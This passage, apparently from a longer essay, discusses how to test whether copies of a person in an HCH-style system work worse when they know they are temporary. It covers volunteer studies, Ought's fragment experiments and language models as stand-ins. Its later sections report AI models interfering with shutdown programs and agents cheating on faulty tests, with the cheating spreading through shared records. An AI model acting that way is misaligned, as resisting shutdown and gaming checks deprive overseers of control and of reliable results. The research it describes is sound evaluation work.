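| Proofs and calculations | Agreement before copying, starting from the saved state of a copy that has adjusted | Informed copies make many more mistakes than the original does |
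| Advice on contested questions | The same, with the news well before the question | Informed copies reach different verdicts from the original |
| Finding out how Hugh acts on an ordinary day | Standing consent, with few copies, short runs and debriefing | Copies guess that they are in a test, or object once they learn the truth |

None of these tasks calls for concealment without prior consent. Concealment might spare the most distress in a single short run, but preparing one copy properly also takes the least effort there. In a large tree of copies, at least one will almost certainly find out what it is.

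What copies say after a debriefing should count most in revising the table. If nearly all say they would rather not have known, standing consent becomes reasonable for ordinary work too, at least in small groups. If they say they feel cheated, even though they remember agreeing, the designer should stop using standing consent and tell every copy the truth from the start.

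## Testing for these effects before relying on the answers

Copies who know the truth and say they are content may still do worse work than Hugh does at his desk. They may not notice this, just as the students who heard the seizure denied that the other listeners had affected them. The designer therefore has to judge the copies' work by their answers. Unlike an ordinary employer, he can compare those answers with the original's, since the original can do the same work in the same kind of room while knowing that he will go home afterward.

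### What to look for

The table lists six signs that learning the truth has affected a copy. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter work | Minutes spent and words written, compared with the original on similar pages | The copy leaves out what another Hugh would already know |
| Fewer checks | Share of deliberately planted errors that it finds | The errors are in a field Hugh knows badly |
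| Agreement without argument | How often it accepts false claims, and whether it gives a reason | The fragment lacks the facts that would raise a doubt |
| Refusals | Share of blanks and "no progress" answers for each type of question | The question makes no sense or needs more than an hour |
| Messages about itself | Share of answers that mention the author's own situation | The copy is warning the reader that it ran out of time |
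| Answers that vary with what it was told | Verdicts on one question from copies who received different information | The information changed the job, or the copies differ by chance |

Combining measurements can often rule out a harmless explanation for a difference between the copies and the original. If the copies write 300 words where the original writes 500, but find as many planted errors as he does, they are probably being brief. If they also miss more errors, they are probably skimming.

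The last row needs three groups of copies. The operators could tell two groups the same thing and tell the third something different, such as how many other copies there are. The difference between the first two groups' answers shows how much answers vary by chance. If the third group's answers differ from theirs by much more than that, what the operators said is probably the cause.

### People who worked on fragments

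The nearest real trials are Ought's experiments on dividing difficult thinking among people who each see only a small part of it. In its Relay project (Ought, 2018), each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left notes and code for the next player. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four of them.

That sounds worse than it was. The players spent about 47 hours in total, or 70 minutes per puzzle, and some puzzles could take one person longer than that. Fifteen puzzles received fewer than five attempts. Some players might have failed even working alone with plenty of time.

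The players' reports are more useful than the score. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to learn to make the next player's job easier instead of trying to get as far as they could themselves.

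Another project, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. Seven to ten people met online for an hour at a time and mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each person saw one small part of the work, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass smaller questions on to others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on how many characters each person could read and write. The participants also never fully agreed on rules, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use well.

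In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) studied whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. The arguments supported 24 true and 25 false claims about film reviews. A judge saw a claim with either a few short quotations for and against it or the smaller claims that supported it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Under one way of combining their estimates, 9 of the 25 false claims passed. In eight of those cases, the judges did not notice that an important piece of evidence was missing. A stricter rule let only one false claim through but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the data.

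Unlike the copies, these people went home afterwards, and many came back for another session. Relay's players could look up what had happened to their puzzles. They were also different people, so each had some chance of seeing what the last one had missed, which a second Hugh might not. The experiments therefore don't show how a copy would feel, but they show that people rush, miss errors and agree too easily when they work on fragments, even if they have nothing to be upset about. If the designer compared Hugh's copies with Hugh working on whole problems at his own pace, the designer might blame the copies' situation for faults that come from the fragments. The original Hugh needs to work on fragments too, with the same time limit.

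### A study with living volunteers

Researchers could test three parts of the copy's situation on living people. Volunteers would spend an afternoon checking invoices that contain planted errors, and the researchers would score only the third page. Before that page, three separate coin tosses would decide what each volunteer hears:

- This is his last page, or he will get another one afterwards.
- Fifty other people are checking the same page, or he is the only one.
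- The researchers will file his answer without a name and never mention it again, or they will put his name on it and tell him next week how it was used.

The researchers can make all of these statements true. They would keep everyone until four o'clock, so nobody could leave early by rushing the last page. The third condition is the least realistic, because the volunteer will still remember the work himself.

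To measure accuracy, the researchers would count the planted errors he finds and subtract false alarms. To measure effort, the computer would show one line of the invoice at a time and record how long he looks at it. At the end he would enter on the computer which lines he had checked, and the researchers would compare his answer with the record to measure honesty. The consent form should mention the recording, though knowing about it may make some people more honest.

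The number of volunteers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. For 0.44, the average effect in the older studies of social loafing, that comes to about 82 per group. For 0.2, it is about 393. The smaller effect is the safer one to plan for, since published averages tend to be too high.

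| What the study should detect | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.44 from any one condition | 82 | 164 |
| An effect of 0.2 from any one condition | 393 | 786 |
| A difference of 0.2 between people with all three conditions and people with none | 393 | 3,144 |

The first two totals are enough for all three conditions, because every volunteer counts in each comparison. The last row requires more volunteers because three coin tosses produce eight combinations, and the comparison uses only two of them. It is still the most relevant row, since a copy learns everything at once. With 3,144 people, the researchers could also test whether one condition changes the effect of another by 0.2.

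Three conditions and three scores give nine comparisons. If none of the conditions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one looked significant. The researchers should therefore name one main score in advance, and accuracy is the obvious choice.

### Why finding nothing would not be enough

Suppose 786 people take part and those on their last page do exactly as well as the others. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, which would rule out all but a small average effect. But these participants would expect their lives to continue after the last page. Someone who hardly cares about reaching the end of a day's work may care a great deal if his life will end when he finishes.

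An average effect of zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions. If a last page makes half of people more careful and the other half less careful by the same amount, the average doesn't change. But Hugh and all his copies would be in the same half. The designer could have each shortlisted candidate repeat the afternoon many times to learn how that person reacts.

The designer would learn more from a clear effect than from finding none. If people put less effort into a page because it is their last before four o'clock, the designer has good reason to worry that a copy would do the same, though the copy might try harder because his situation is more serious.

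### Language models as stand-ins

Language models are much cheaper to test than people, and a researcher can often truthfully tell one that the conversation will end after it answers. The results would be useful evidence about Hugh's copies if models could predict how particular people react to new situations.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that imitate people, including one that simulates 1,052 real individuals. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built that system from two-hour interviews. They reported in 2024 that it matched people's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 studies. The twins gave the right answer about 75% of the time, but their answers correlated with the real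 people's at only about 0.2. A model can be right fairly often by giving the answer most people would give, even if it captures little of how one person differs from another.

The critics Olteanu and colleagues discuss have found that models smooth out the differences within social groups and tend to describe a group as outsiders see it. The second fault would matter a great deal here because nobody has ever been a short-lived copy, so everything a model has read about being one comes from people who imagined it. Like Goranson's healthy volunteers, a model asked to play Hugh's copy may get the tone wrong and produce the despair novelists expect or the calm Hanson expects.

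Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered more often with a program meant to shut them down when told they would never run again. This resembles a human copy trying to escape, but the models may have been imitating familiar stories. The experiment also didn't measure how carefully the models worked.

A researcher could test whether the quality of the work changes by giving a model the same proofs with and without a sentence saying that it is a temporary copy on its last task. A third set of trials should include an equally odd but harmless sentence, because any unexpected line may change a model's answers. This test would take little effort and could reveal confusing instructions before volunteers or copies see them.

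### Cheating that spreads between models

The largest recent study of groups of models, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), examined cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report that the test was faulty.

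When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Among agents who saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too.

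Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

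Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so a fresh start removed most of the bad habit. This is a point in favour of HCH, where every question goes to a new, short-lived copy, and a warning about strong HCH, where a shared memory could spread a bad example to the whole tree.

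These results apply most directly if the "copies" are trained models, and they are weak evidence about people. Models learn from human writing, including stories about clones and doomed workers, and their developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. If a model cheats after reading that the system accepted a cheat, it may be reproducing how people behave, responding to its training, or simply using the only code it has seen pass the test. None of the agents learned that it was temporary or on its last task, so the experiments don't test whether knowing this makes anyone careless.

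The number of agents also overstates the strength of the evidence, because six commercial models took part and one of them supplied about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents. Thousands of runs of one model are little help in predicting how another will behave. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when its record showed one accepted cheat. Since the models differ that much from one another, none of them can safely be used to predict what Hugh would do.

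Trials of Hugh's own copies avoid this problem, but testing copies one at a time could miss group effects. If the real tree will have a shared memory, the trial needs one too. The operators could put one careless answer in the shared memory, mark it as accepted, and see how many copies follow it.

### Testing Hugh's own copies

Once trial copies exist, the best test is to give similar pages, some with planted errors, to both the copies and the original. Both should know that errors have been planted, but not on which pages. The operators then don't have to lie about the work, and they can keep planting errors after the real work begins.

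Suppose Hugh finds 90% of the errors at his desk and the designer would accept 85% from a copy. Each page has one error, and the designer uses a one-sided 5% test. If the copies are in fact as good as Hugh, each side must check about 450 pages to have an 80% chance of showing that the copies are at most five points worse. The copies could finish in an hour, each with a different page, but Hugh would need about eleven working weeks at an hour per page. Even with unlimited copies, he would still have to check about 220 pages.

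To test judgement, where there are no planted errors to find, the designer could ask the original and his copies 100 questions about matters such as punishment or risk, and look at the ones on which their verdicts differ. If they differ on 20 and the copies are harsher on 15, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The original should answer the questions twice, some weeks apart, since his own opinions may also change.

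A pass applies only to the saved state, the terms and the kind of task that the operators tested. If they change how long the copies run or what they tell the copies, they should test again. The copies may also pass one test and fail the other. If they find errors as well as Hugh does but give harsher verdicts, the designer can use them to check proofs and ask Hugh about the people sleeping in the park.
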